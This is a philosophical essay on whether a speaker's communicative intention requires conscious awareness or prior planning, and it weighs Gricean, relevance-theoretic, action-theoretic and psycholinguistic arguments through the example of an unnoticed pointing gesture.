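# Whether communicative intention requires conscious planning

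## What a communicative intention is, and two ways it might be conscious

A communicative intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience partly by having the audience recognise that very intention. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, and much of the later work on how people understand one another starts from some version of it. People also convey a lot that they never planned to, for example through a hand movement or tone of voice. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such signals can still be part of what the speaker intends to communicate. The answer affects how much weight to give people's own accounts of what they meant. The question has recently come up for language models too (AI systems that produce text), since their output reads like communication whether or not anything in them intends it.

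Suppose a man asks a woman the way to the station. "Turn at the bakery," she says, and her hand sweeps to the left as she speaks. She did not plan the gesture, and a minute later she does not remember making it. The man turns left at the bakery and finds the station. She didn't say which way to turn, so he can only have learned it from her hand. Was "left" part of what she meant to convey?

One reason to say yes is that she knew the way was left, and her hand supplied the one fact missing from her sentence just when he needed it. But it sounds odd to say that someone meant something by a movement she doesn't know she made.

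### Grice's three clauses

A signal is a word, gesture, tone or expression whose function is to convey something. A footprint in mud is a mere sign, because it is evidence that somebody walked there but doesn't have the function of conveying this. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, drew a related distinction between two uses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, then he has measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called this non-natural meaning, and he thought that explaining it required appealing to somebody's intentions.

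He started from speaker meaning, which is what a person means by an utterance or gesture on one occasion, as opposed to what the words mean in the language. Speaker meaning doesn't require words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes someone who answers "How are you feeling?" by pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. No convention connects aspirin bottles with feeling ill, yet she plainly means that she isn't well. In the same way, the sweep of a hand can have speaker meaning without having a conventional meaning.

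Grice reached his analysis by proposing a condition, finding a counterexample, and adding another condition. The first condition was that the speaker intends to get an audience to believe something. A man who leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, has such an intention but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. His scheme depends on the detective not working out what he is up to, so Grice added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise the intention. The next counterexample was Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention, but Grice did not want to say that he has *told* her anything, because she can see for herself that John is dead.

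To find what was missing, Grice compared a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of a certain Mr Y being much too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have had its effect even if Mr X had come across it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X will learn nothing from the drawing unless he takes the man to be informing him of something and not merely doodling. Grice counted the drawing as a case of meaning and the photograph as no such case. With that the analysis is complete. A speaker means something by an utterance when she intends

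1. that her audience respond in a certain way, for instance by forming a belief;
2. that the audience recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding in that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives an everyday example that meets all three conditions. A driver at night flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to take that recognition as a reason for the belief. "Utterance" is a very broad term here that includes gestures, grunts and groans. Grice contrasted a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving; only the wave depends on the driver understanding what the policeman wants.

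The sweep of the woman's hand is closer to the drawing than to the photograph, because a hand moving left is evidence about the layout of a town only by way of the person moving it. This makes the last of the three clauses look the least troublesome, but the man could get from her hand to "left" in two ways. He may take her to be showing him the way, or he may treat the movement as a symptom of how she is picturing the streets, much as one reads displeasure off a face. In a similar case that Grice discussed, a spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, while a deliberate frown can mean displeasure in the non-natural sense, and the onlooker may end up with the same belief from either. The fact that the man turned left therefore settles very little, since he would have done so on either reading and the clauses are conditions on what the woman intended.

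Her wish for the man to reach the station doesn't settle the question either, because Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention bears on what she means, not the further results she hopes for. She would need to intend the man to take the direction to be left, and also intend him to recognise that intention and rely on it. Could she have had both intentions about a movement she never noticed? Grice's clauses contain no condition about awareness or planning, though he remarked in the same paper that explicitly formulated intentions are comparatively rare.

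### Informative and communicative intentions

Critics have objected to the first and third clauses in particular. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, pointed out that a person can assert something without intending anybody to believe it. For example, a student who gives 1815 as the date of Waterloo is not trying to change the examiner's mind. The third clause concerns how the intended response comes about, so rejecting the first clause means rejecting the third as well. Recanati concluded that the communicative intention must be something like the second clause, suitably reworded.

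The psychologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson gave up the third clause for a different reason. Meaning something shades into showing it, with no natural point where one stops and the other starts, so they wanted one account to cover the whole range. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015), they take up Grice's example of someone who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg. The bandage alone is weak evidence that he can't play, but the fact that he displays it in reply makes up for that. If the leg were in a plaster cast, it would be stronger evidence, and his intention would contribute less.

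They built it from two intentions, one nested inside the other:

- The informative intention is to make a set of propositions manifest, or more manifest, to the audience.
- The communicative intention is to make it mutually manifest to both parties that the communicator has this informative intention.

In the technical sense used here, a proposition is manifest to a person to the extent that she is likely to entertain it and accept it as true. It is mutually manifest when it is manifest to two people in a situation they can both tell they share. An informative intention is an intention to make the audience aware of some content, whether or not anyone recognises the intention. The man with the handkerchief has an informative intention but conceals it. A communicative intention is an intention to make it mutually manifest that one has an informative intention.

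On this account, a communicator needs to spell out very little to herself. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Mary and Peter have just arrived at the seaside, and Mary opens the window and sniffs, appreciatively and rather obviously. She wants Peter to notice something, but if asked what, she could probably say only that she wanted to share an impression with him. Sperber and Wilson still count this as full communication, because a description can identify what she intended (roughly, whatever relevant things her sniff made more manifest to them both) without her having gone through the items. By that standard, "left" can count as communication even though the woman in the directions case never framed the separate thought "I shall now let him know that it's left."

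But Mary's sniff is a performance, done openly for Peter. The woman openly gives directions, and her hand moves while she does so, but the sweep on its own is not a performance of that sort. If the unit that counts is the whole act of directing the man, voice and hand together, then "left" is arguably among the things she openly made manifest. That claim looks much weaker if the sweep needs a communicative intention of its own. An intermediate possibility is that her hand moved to let the man know the way, without any aim about whether he recognised that purpose. She would then have had an informative intention about "left" without a communicative one.

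### Awareness and planning are separate

To plan a signal consciously is to represent, with awareness and before acting, what one will convey and how. Conscious planning therefore combines awareness with preparation, but a person can have either one without the other.

| | Prepared in advance | Not prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is aware of it** | A wedding toast that the speaker has rehearsed | A spontaneous remark that the speaker hears herself make and would stand by |
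| **Speaker is not aware of it** | Grammar, such as saying "an" because the next word will be "orange" | A blush, or a gesture the speaker doesn't notice |

In the grammar cell, a speaker who says "an orange" must have "orange" prepared in some form before she says "an", since otherwise she could just as well have said "a". Hardly anyone is aware of this preparation, and nobody would call it a plan in the sense that the toast is one. Still, it shows that "unplanned" and "unaware" are different objections to a signal. Someone who argues that the woman can't have meant "left" because she didn't plan it has to explain spontaneous remarks, which people mean all the time. Someone who argues instead that she was unaware of it avoids that problem, but has to explain why awareness should matter so much.

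The sweep and the blush both go in the bottom right cell, which is a problem because blushing isn't something a person does. If the table included every distinction, the case that the woman meant "left" would be about as strong as the case that a person who blushes means that he is embarrassed. Whether the case for the sweep is stronger depends on whether the sweep was an action of hers, which is a question for the philosophy of action.

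### Intention without a prior decision

An older theory held that behaviour is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. Pacherie (2000) explains in *The content of intentions* that one difficulty with this theory was that many actions, especially automatic ones, don't seem to follow a conscious intention to perform them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who is sitting and thinking about a philosophical problem when he suddenly gets up and starts pacing the room. Getting up and pacing are actions, even though the man formed no intention beforehand to do them.

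Searle answered by distinguishing two kinds of intention. An agent forms a prior intention before the action begins. An intention in action starts the movement and guides it until the action is complete. On this view every action has an intention in action, but only some also have a prior intention. The pacing man has only an intention in action. Proust (2012), in *Action*, notes that actions like his still share part of the structure of planned ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) likewise allows that a person can wave an arm intentionally without planning to.

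An intention in action can be conscious, in which case the agent has what Searle called an experience of acting, but according to Pacherie it need not be. This experience is distinct from the feeling of one's body moving. When an electrode stimulates a patient's motor cortex, his hand moves and he feels it move, but he reports no experience of acting. So a hand movement could be a real action, guided by an intention, without the agent noticing it. If the sweep is like that, it is an action, unlike the blush.

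On Searle's account, this may not get us very far towards "left". He took the object of a prior intention to be a whole action, such as crossing the street, and the object of an intention in action to be only the bodily movement. An intention in action behind the sweep would then be aimed at the hand's going left, which falls short of the man's learning that the station is to the left. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, offered a simpler picture. A woman on the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. It turns green and she sets off, and according to McDowell her intention doesn't produce further intentions directed at her legs. The same intention is now in action, and its object is still crossing the street. When somebody crosses on the spur of the moment, the intention is in action from the start.

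McDowell was not writing about gesture, but his account fits the friendlier reading of the directions case. The woman could have a single intention, to tell the man the way, that guides both her voice and her hand, with no separate intention for the sweep. But McDowell also argued that to be partway across a street intentionally, a person has to keep track of how far they have got. This condition counts against the friendlier reading, because a woman who has no idea that her hand has already given the direction does not seem to be keeping track of how much she has told the man. If he now asked "Left or right?", she might well answer "Left" as though for the first time.

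### Plans, and doing things intentionally

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) wrote that "we are planning creatures", and he took intentions to be typically elements in plans that people use to coordinate what they do over time and with one another. This is why intentions have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Somebody can sensibly want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman thought that philosophers should therefore begin with intentions for the future and work back to what he called present-directed intentions, which he matched with Searle's intentions in action.

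Bratman argued that to do something intentionally, a person must intend *something*, but need not have planned or intended that very thing. In his example, a player has two video games, one for each hand, and a target to hit in each. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but each shot is difficult and there is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. She hits target 1, by skill and in the way she was trying to. Surely she hits it intentionally. But if she intended to hit it, she must equally have intended to hit target 2, since she was trying for each in the same way. She would then have been irrational, because she would have had two intentions that she knew could not both succeed. Since her strategy is not irrational, Bratman concluded that she hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

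On Bratman's view, the woman on the street corner may have conveyed "left" intentionally, in the course of carrying out her intention to direct the man to the station, without having intended to convey "left". Grice's clauses and Sperber and Wilson's definitions are both about what the communicator intends, so on this view it would not be enough to show that the sweep was an intentional action. But Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, also describes partial prior plans that settle some questions about the future, leave the agent with problems about means, and filter the solutions. "Direct him to the station" is a partial plan of this kind. A leftward sweep fills it in, while a rightward one would have defeated it. The planning theory leaves room for disagreement about whether a detail that fits a person's plan so well thereby counts as something she intended.

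The question about the sweep is therefore what makes the content a signal conveys part of the speaker's communicative intention. She may need to have decided on the signal beforehand, or to be aware of it as she produces it. If she must be aware of it, she may need to be aware of the movement itself or of what it conveys. Alternatively, it may be enough that an intention in action guided the signal, whether or not she noticed it, or that the signal served a plan she already had. It is also possible that none of these is required.

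## The view that speakers must be aware of what they intend to convey

The obvious reason to deny that the woman meant "left" is that she was unaware of conveying it. Philosophers have given at least three arguments that this matters, and a fourth comes from a psychologist's model of speech production. The arguments don't all require speakers to have the same kind of awareness, and only one requires any planning.

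### The unconscious bus conductor

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Meaning and Consciousness*, goes back to Grice's bus conductor, who rings the bell three times to mean that the bus is full. Could he mean this unconsciously? He would find himself ringing the bell without knowing why, and perhaps tell himself that he liked the sound. All the while he would unconsciously have the three intentions that Grice's analysis requires. McGinn thinks that this story makes no sense. His argument is roughly this:

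1. A speaker means something only if she has intentions of the kind Grice described.
2. Nobody can have intentions that complicated without paying attention to them.
3. A speaker who means something also knows what she means, so she must be aware of those intentions.
4. Therefore, speakers are always conscious of what they mean.

People can tie their shoelaces while thinking about something else, but McGinn denies that anyone can tell a friend to remember the milk while concentrating on a chess problem. He makes this claim only about what speakers mean. The rules of grammar may well operate unconsciously, and people can speak with an aggression or bias they don't know they have.

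The second premise is awkward for McGinn. Ordinary speakers would struggle to state a three-part Gricean intention, and the Open University's *How successful is Grice's theory of the meaning of utterances?* suggests they aren't conscious of having one either. At most they are aware of wanting to produce a certain sentence, or to communicate in some loose way. If complicated intentions must be conscious, people hardly ever have them, and hardly anybody means anything. McGinn can avoid this conclusion, because he allows that consciousness may be a separate requirement that Grice should have added. But then his argument depends almost entirely on how absurd the conductor example seems.

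The conductor does seem absurd, but he is unaware of everything he is supposed to mean, whereas the woman knows she is directing the man to the station and is unaware of one detail. McGinn grants that there can be "unconscious insinuations in what someone consciously means". He would presumably count "left" among these insinuations, as something that came out while she meant something else. The conductor example doesn't show that this would be right, since nobody in it consciously means anything.

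### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from action in general. In the extracts from her book *Intention* in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, she describes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made him jump can explain what happened, but he has no such reason. A person who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question altogether.

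An action has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. A man sawing a plank may not know that the plank is oak, that it belongs to Smith, or that his saw is squeaking. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water that he knows to be poisoned into the cistern of a house, and the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm as he works. If asked why he is poisoning the people inside, he can give a reason. But he may say he didn't realise he was beating out a rhythm, in which case he is poisoning them intentionally but not beating out the rhythm intentionally.

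To apply this to communication, one has to add a premise about meaning, which is the third one here:

1. A person does something intentionally only if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it.
2. The question doesn't apply if she is unaware that she is doing it.
3. A person means something by a signal only if she conveys it intentionally.
4. Therefore, nobody means something that she is unaware of conveying.

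A woman who points left without noticing might, when a man asks her why, say "Was I?" and then add that she must have been showing him the way. She would be inferring this from the movement of her hand, as a bystander could. According to Pacherie, in *Conscious Intentions*, Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observing them, so a reason the woman reconstructs afterwards would not make the pointing intentional.

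A man who saws a plank without knowing that it is oak doesn't saw oak intentionally, even though sawing the plank and sawing oak are one action. So it doesn't help to reply that directing the stranger and showing him "left" are one action under two descriptions. A better objection is that the sweep isn't much like the rhythm of the pump. Any other rhythm would have suited the man at the pump just as well, but a sweep to the right would have sent the stranger the wrong way. The two count alike under Anscombe's test because it depends on what the agent knows she is doing, not on whether the movement serves her purpose. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has a reason to doubt the first two premises.

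### The meaning-intention problem

Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher of language in Grice's tradition, used the awareness requirement against other people's theories. "Alice believes that George Eliot is a man" may be true while "Alice believes that Mary Ann Evans is a man" is false, even though both names belong to the same novelist. Some philosophers explain this by saying that people who report a belief also refer, without using any word for it, to a way of thinking about the person, which they call a mode of presentation. Schiffer objected that people who report beliefs have no idea that they are referring to any such thing. Rappaport (2017), in *Is There a Meaning-Intention Problem?*, separates several strands in this objection, and the one about awareness goes like this:

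1. If the theory is right, then part of what people mean when they report a belief concerns a mode of presentation.
2. If something is part of what a speaker means, she is consciously aware that it is.
3. Ordinary speakers are not aware of meaning anything about modes of presentation.
4. Therefore, the theory is wrong.

The second premise is a form of transparency, the thesis that speakers have direct and reliable awareness of their own intentions and of what they mean. Schiffer supported it with a comparison aimed at a similar theory about the word "know". He thought that a fluent, sane and alert speaker doesn't assert that it's raining in London while believing that she is asserting that it's raining in Oxford. He concluded that a theory on which people constantly make that sort of mistake must be wrong.

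Rain also provides the standard example of an unspoken meaning that passes the test. Someone in Dublin looks out of the window and says "It's raining." She doesn't name a place, but she is talking about the weather in Dublin, and rain in Lima wouldn't make her remark true. Unnsteinsson (2017), in *Saying without Knowing What or How*, explains why Schiffer and his ally Stephen Neale accept this case. She can answer at once if someone on the phone asks where it's raining, but she won't understand the question if someone asks which mode of presentation she had in mind when she talked about Alice.

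Neale added a problem about silent words, which some linguists and philosophers think sentences contain. "It's raining", for example, might contain one that stands for the place. On Neale and Schiffer's account, a speaker who refers to something with a word must intend her audience to recognise something about that word. It is hard to see how she could intend this about a word she has never heard of. So the speaker in Dublin can mean Dublin, but Neale would doubt that she refers to it with a silent word. The problem is worse for a theorist who proposes silent words for modes of presentation, because on that theory people use things they don't know about to refer to other things they don't know about.

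The rain case requires fairly little awareness. The speaker needn't have had Dublin in mind when she spoke, provided that she can say afterwards where she meant. If the man asks "Which way at the bakery?", the woman will also say "left" immediately, but this only shows that she knows the way. A better test is to ask whether she had already told him. If someone asked the speaker in Dublin whether she had been talking about Dublin, she would say that of course she had. The woman would probably say that she hadn't mentioned left or right yet, so by this standard "left" was not part of what she meant.

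Rappaport thinks that the second premise is false. People said things like "This book weighs five pounds", and communicated complete thoughts, long before anybody knew that weight varies from planet to planet. Most people who say that a flash and a bang happened at the same time have no grasp of reference frames, and even somebody who knows all about hemispheres can say "It's summer" without thinking about them. Neale responded that people who learn about hemispheres can easily say which one is relevant, while even the theorists can't do this for modes of presentation. Rappaport replies that this doesn't help, because most speakers still lack the concept of a reference frame and talk about simultaneity perfectly well. Against Neale's extra problem, he cites the Spanish sentence *Quiere comer* ("He wants to eat"), in which many linguists posit a silent pronoun that few Spanish speakers have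 heard of.

Schiffer could answer that a remark can depend on something without being about it. A medieval merchant's claim about the weight of a sack depended on the Earth for its truth, but it doesn't follow that he meant anything about the Earth. In any case, the examples don't carry over well to the woman's hand. Rappaport himself stresses, following the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, that the Earth is the same for everybody in the conversation, so no speaker's intention has to pick it out. The direction at the bakery could have been left or right, and something about the woman had to settle which one her hand conveyed. (Unnsteinsson's own reply is to attack transparency itself.)

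### Levelt's model of speech production

In *Speaking*, the psycholinguist Willem Levelt (1989) divided speech production into stages. First the speaker settles on a purpose, then selects and orders the information that will serve it. Levelt called the result a preverbal message, a thought ready to be put into words. Formulation then supplies the words and grammar, followed by the sounds. Finally, the muscles of the chest, throat and mouth carry out the plan.

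Levelt thought that the first stage needs the speaker's constant attention, while the later ones are largely automatic. His reasons for the claim about messages come to this:

1. People have endlessly varied things to communicate, and have to find new ways to express them.
2. Automatic processes are fast but inflexible, so this work needs processes under the speaker's central control.
3. Controlled processes need attention, and attending to a process involves some awareness of it.
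4. Therefore, speakers form their messages with awareness.

The later stages of speaking run too fast for people to weigh the alternatives. Speakers produce two or three words a second, from a vocabulary of many tens of thousands, and about fifteen speech sounds a second. According to Bock and Levelt (1994), the processes that choose words and build a grammatical frame are no more open to conscious experience than the corresponding processes in a listener. McGinn drew much the same line between meaning and grammar, but Levelt treats it as a hypothesis about how the mind divides its labour, and experiments could count against it.

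Speakers also monitor what they are about to say. One of Levelt's speakers, describing a pattern of shapes, said "To the left side of the purple disk is a v-, a horizontal line." He was presumably about to say "vertical" and caught himself as he began the word. Levelt counted this monitoring as a controlled process too, and remarked that people hardly ever correct themselves without a touch of awareness.

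Levelt qualified the second premise himself. Adults have had so much practice talking that they can retrieve whole messages from memory, and they mostly know when to take a turn or how polite to be without thinking it through. He added that they can easily attend to these things and change them when the conversation calls for it, but being able to attend to them doesn't mean they are doing so. He also appealed to introspection, since people notice themselves considering alternatives as they speak. This is weak evidence for a claim about all messages, because a speaker wouldn't notice any messages she formed unconsciously. In *Are there communicative intentions?*, Mazzone and Campisi go further, arguing that habit and social routine trigger much of ordinary talk.

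Still, the idea that speech begins with an intention has lasted. Levelt (1993) wrote that speaking starts with a communicative intention in Grice's sense, which the speaker "decides to express", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also begins its account of speaking with an intention to express something.

### Planning in advance, and the regress

Of the four arguments, only Levelt's involves preparing a message before expressing it. McGinn's conductor has to know what he means while he rings the bell, but he needn't have decided on it earlier. Someone can be asked Anscombe's question while sawing a plank, and can answer without mentioning any earlier decision. Anscombe also didn't think that anything extra in the mind had to accompany the sawing. Speaks (2004) covers her discussion of intentional actions without "extra features" under a separate heading in *A guide to Anscombe’s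 Intention, §§1-31*. Schiffer's speaker only has to be able to say what she meant.

Even Levelt required very little planning. On his model, a speaker begins to talk long before the whole message is ready. For example, a speaker saying "John played in Amsterdam last week" is already putting the place into words while he says "John played", and is still working out the part of the message about the time. He has to prepare each part slightly before he says it, but he doesn't have to plan the whole sentence in advance.

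A good reason not to require conscious planning is that the requirement leads to a regress. Suppose a signal is intended only if the speaker consciously planned it. Planning is also something people do, so if they do it intentionally, they must have consciously planned to plan, and so on without end, and nobody would ever speak. One could stop the regress by saying that plans simply occur to people without their intending to make them. But if an unplanned plan can make a signal intended, it is unclear why an unplanned signal could not be intended too.

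The best reply drops the requirement of an earlier plan but keeps the requirement of awareness. A speaker who blurts out a remark can know what she means as she says it, and this awareness is part of the act rather than a separate act before it. Searle's intentions in action and Bratman's present-directed intentions are both compatible with this, since neither depends on an earlier decision.

McGinn holds that speakers must be conscious of their own conscious intentions. A new regress would begin if they also had to be conscious of *that* consciousness, but he doesn't say that they do, and nothing in the case of the conductor suggests it. The conductor doesn't know what he means, and knowing it would be enough to solve his problem.

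### What conscious intentions are for

If awareness during the act is what counts, it would help to know what that awareness does. Pacherie compares several answers. One, from Bratman's planning theory, is that people have limited time to think when they act, so it helps to decide some things beforehand and rely on those decisions. David Velleman objected that this leaves spontaneous intentions with no purpose. It doesn't even cover every decision that people could make early. A voter may benefit from thinking about the candidates in advance, but she gains nothing by deciding before she reaches the booth.

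Velleman found another answer in Anscombe, that intentions give people knowledge of what they are doing. Velleman himself suspected that intentions have no purpose and are a by-product of curiosity in self-aware creatures. Pacherie thinks that all these answers neglect the control of actions already under way, although she accepts that much of this control is unconscious. In one experiment she describes, people reached for a target that sometimes jumped, and shouted when they noticed the jump. Their hands had begun to correct course more than 300 milliseconds before the shout. In another, people were told to stop if the target moved, yet for about 200 milliseconds they couldn't help following it. But when a red and a green target swapped colours and people had to reach for the green one, they made no automatic corrections, and correcting the movement took noticeably longer. Pacherie concludes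 that some corrections need conscious control.

Pacherie herself proposes that conscious control matters most when people act together. She cites a study in which the psychologist Herbert Clark filmed pairs of people assembling a television stand. One pair, Ann and Burton, keep checking with each other which part is which and what to do next. Each has to tell the other what they believe and intend, and Pacherie argues that people can't intentionally communicate their own beliefs and intentions unless they are aware of them. She calls this story a "creation myth", meaning a speculation about why the capacity exists.

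The proposal gives only limited support to the awareness requirement. Ann and Burton are often talking about their own intentions, whereas the woman at the street corner was talking about the town. Awareness would have been useful to her, because if the man had looked puzzled, she couldn't have repeated or withdrawn a gesture she didn't know she had made. This is a reason for people to be aware of most of what they convey, but it doesn't show that they must be aware of each signal to mean anything by it.

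Part of Pacherie's account even supports treating the sweep as intentionally controlled. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, she says that a person can have intentional control over an action that only automatic processes are steering, so long as the person would have consciously taken over if those processes had failed. If the woman would have caught her hand starting to the right, as Levelt's speaker caught "vertical", then she had the sweep under control in this sense without ever noticing it. Such control is not enough for her to have meant "left", but it makes the sweep much less like the rhythm of the pump.

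## The view that a speaker can intend a meaning without being aware of it

A tacit intention guides what a person does even though she isn't aware of it or couldn't put it into words. If people can have tacit intentions about what they convey, the woman may have meant "left" without knowing it. Philosophers who take this view can keep Grice's idea that a speaker's intentions determine what she means. They disagree with McGinn and Schiffer about whether she has to know what those intentions are.

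### Grice on conscious plans

On the last pages of *Meaning*, Grice denied that he wanted to fill people's talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers do sometimes have a conscious plan, for example when they ask themselves how to get something across. Grice thought that such a plan was good but not conclusive evidence of what a speaker means, because someone can announce that he is going to use a familiar expression in a new sense and then slip back into the old one.

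Grice added a case without words. A man plans to throw a letter in the dustbin, but takes it to the post instead, and realizes what he is doing as he lifts his hand. He might say that he didn't intend to do this, or he might say, "I suppose I must have been intending to put it in." Grice allowed either answer. If the second is true, the man had an intention he had to discover, and it went against the only plan he had consciously made.

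Speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly, so people need other evidence of what a speaker intends. Grice thought that they start by presuming she intends to convey what her words normally convey, unless they have a good reason to think otherwise, such as that she never learned the normal usage. If they are still in doubt, they look at the context and her obvious purposes. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Sometimes they ask the speaker afterwards. But Grice remarked that when a philosopher explains an obscure passage in his own work, his answer may be more like a decision about how to take the words than a memory of what he meant.

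By these criteria, the woman probably did mean "left". People who sweep a hand to the left while giving directions normally mean "left", and that meaning suited her obvious purpose. Only her own answer would count against it. However, these are criteria for judging what somebody intends, and they can mislead. If her arm had merely twitched to the left at the right moment, a bystander using them would have credited her with the same intention.

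Grice also said only that speakers rarely *formulate* their intentions. People can be aware of things they haven't put into words, so McGinn could accept everything he says on these pages. The Open University course, which doubts that speakers are conscious of their three-part intentions, also suggests a reply for Grice. At first, people type or play an instrument deliberately, but with practice they stop having to think about it. This could explain how speakers come to have three-part intentions without noticing, because every act of communication has the same three parts. The explanation is less helpful with "left", which was the only new information the woman conveyed.

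### Unnsteinsson's three assumptions

Unnsteinsson argues directly against transparency, the assumption behind Schiffer's meaning-intention problem. He divides it into three claims:

1. Speakers have transparent, privileged access to what they consciously intend and mean.
2. What speakers consciously intend and mean is identical to what they really intend and mean.
3. Speakers need interpretation and inference to understand what other people mean, but not to understand what they themselves mean.

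The second claim matters most for the woman on the street corner. She could know all her conscious intentions perfectly and still have meant "left", as long as she also had intentions she wasn't conscious of.

Unnsteinsson begins by distinguishing what a speaker intends from what she believes she intends. Suppose a man holding a fishing rod says "Meet me at the bank." His friend expects to find him by the river, but the man meant the place where he keeps his money. On Grice's view, he meant this because he intended it. The friend's belief about his intention doesn't change what he meant, and Unnsteinsson points out that the man's own belief about it doesn't either. The man usually has more evidence than his friend does, including his own mental images, but his belief can still be mistaken.

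So someone can accept Grice's theory and reject transparency. This doesn't show that transparency is false, since people might have a correct belief about every intention they form. Unnsteinsson therefore needs cases in which people intend something without knowing it, and he looks first in phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages.

According to Sylvain Bromberger and Morris Halle, a phonologist's transcription of the word "red" stands for the intentions behind the speaker's mouth movements. Somebody who knows no English could make the same sounds by chance, without intending to say an English word. On this theory, speakers intend to produce morphemes, which are the stems and affixes that make up words. "Anarchic" has three of them: "an", "arch" and "ic". Most people who say the word don't know this, and many have never heard of morphemes. Because the irregular plurals "children",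 "geese" and "alumni" are formed so differently, Bromberger and Halle posit an abstract element, written Q, which has no pronunciation of its own. Unnsteinsson infers that people who talk about geese must in some sense intend to utter Q.

One can reply that these aren't really intentions. This reply can draw on a distinction Rappaport makes for another purpose, between what a speaker intends and what she must do to carry out her intention. To say the word "to", she must make an alveolar stop, briefly blocking the air with her tongue just behind her upper teeth, but this need not be part of *what* she intends. The same may be true of morphemes. Unnsteinsson concedes that his argument so far may seem only to shift the problem elsewhere, and that many theorists regard talk of phonetic intentions as a figure of speech. His other two arguments are about ordinary intentions.

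### Knowing one's own mind by interpretation

The first of these arguments comes from Peter Carruthers, whose *How we know our own minds* (2009) compared four accounts of how knowing one's own mind is related to knowing other people's. Three allow that people can introspect attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Carruthers defended the fourth, which holds that people learn about their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds. *The Opacity of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others.

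People work out what others are thinking by interpreting what they see and hear. Carruthers thinks that they work out their own thoughts in the same way, except that they can also use their mental images and memories. Peters (2014) explains in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* that Carruthers accepts that people have direct access to their own sensations and feelings, but denies that they have direct access to their intentions.

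People interpret other speakers without noticing it. They hear a remark and find themselves believing that the speaker meant a certain thing, often before she has finished the sentence. So even if they never notice themselves interpreting their own intentions, as most will object, they may still be doing it. Carruthers also argues that the human mind automatically treats itself as transparent, so that anyone who thinks she has a certain intention takes it for granted that she has it. Some experiments on split-brain patients suggest that a made-up intention can then seem as obvious to her as a real one.

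Carruthers supports his theory by arguing that early humans were under strong pressure to predict what other people would do, so they evolved an ability to read minds. The simplest hypothesis, he argues, is that they then used it on themselves. Some psychologists and philosophers think the reverse, that people understand others by extending an ability to know their own minds. In an exchange with one critic, Georges Rey, Carruthers (2011) agreed that they both accepted that people sometimes interpret themselves while seeming to introspect. Rey had to accept this, given the evidence. This is enough for Unnsteinsson's purposes, because an interpreter who sometimes relies on indirect evidence can sometimes overlook an intention.

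The stronger claim, that people never have direct access to their intentions, would cause trouble for anyone who thinks speakers must be aware of what they mean. If the claim is true, a theory that requires direct awareness implies that nobody ever means anything, so the theory would have to require only awareness that comes from interpretation. But then it is harder to dismiss the woman's answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" on the ground that she worked it out from the movement of her hand, because according to Carruthers she works out *all* her intentions from evidence of some sort. One can still insist that she should have worked it out at the time. "Left" does differ from the rest of what she meant in this respect, but only in when she formed a fallible belief.

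However, Carruthers's theory is about how people learn of their own intentions. It explains how the woman could have overlooked an intention to convey "left", but it gives no reason to think she had one.

### Fast and slow intentions

Many psychologists think that the mind has two kinds of process, one fast, automatic and unconscious, and the other slow, reflective and conscious. On this view, a person can have conflicting attitudes. For example, a man may sincerely say that no race is inferior to another, while his unreflective behaviour shows that he believes otherwise. Unnsteinsson regards the man's conscious belief as more like a commitment to think and act as an egalitarian would, which the man may fail to keep.

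Unnsteinsson thinks intentions can conflict in the same way. In one of his examples, a hypnotist instructs Beatrix to tell Abigail that she is going to the bank, meaning the bank where her daughter has a savings account. Beatrix comes out of hypnosis and meets Abigail near the river. She is holding her daughter's money box, but also a fishing rod, and the two of them often go fishing. She says she is going to the bank, and consciously takes herself to mean the river bank. Unnsteinsson suggests that if the intention from the hypnosis is still active, both women have misunderstood what Beatrix meant.

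In another example, a conservative called Conn is arguing for tight limits on immigration and says, "But the Polish are hard-working." He may intend his listener to gather that non-white immigrants are not hard-working, while telling himself that he isn't implying this. Hints are easy to deny if somebody objects, and Unnsteinsson argues that this also makes it easy for people to believe their own denials.

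Conn's case is more persuasive than Beatrix's. Unnsteinsson admits that one could also describe Beatrix as having a new conscious intention that replaced the old one, and he thinks only a wider theory could decide between the descriptions. Conn's tacit intention would at least explain why he brought up the Poles at that point in the argument. McGinn could call this an unconscious insinuation, as he presumably would with "left", but Conn's insinuation seems to be aimed at his listener.

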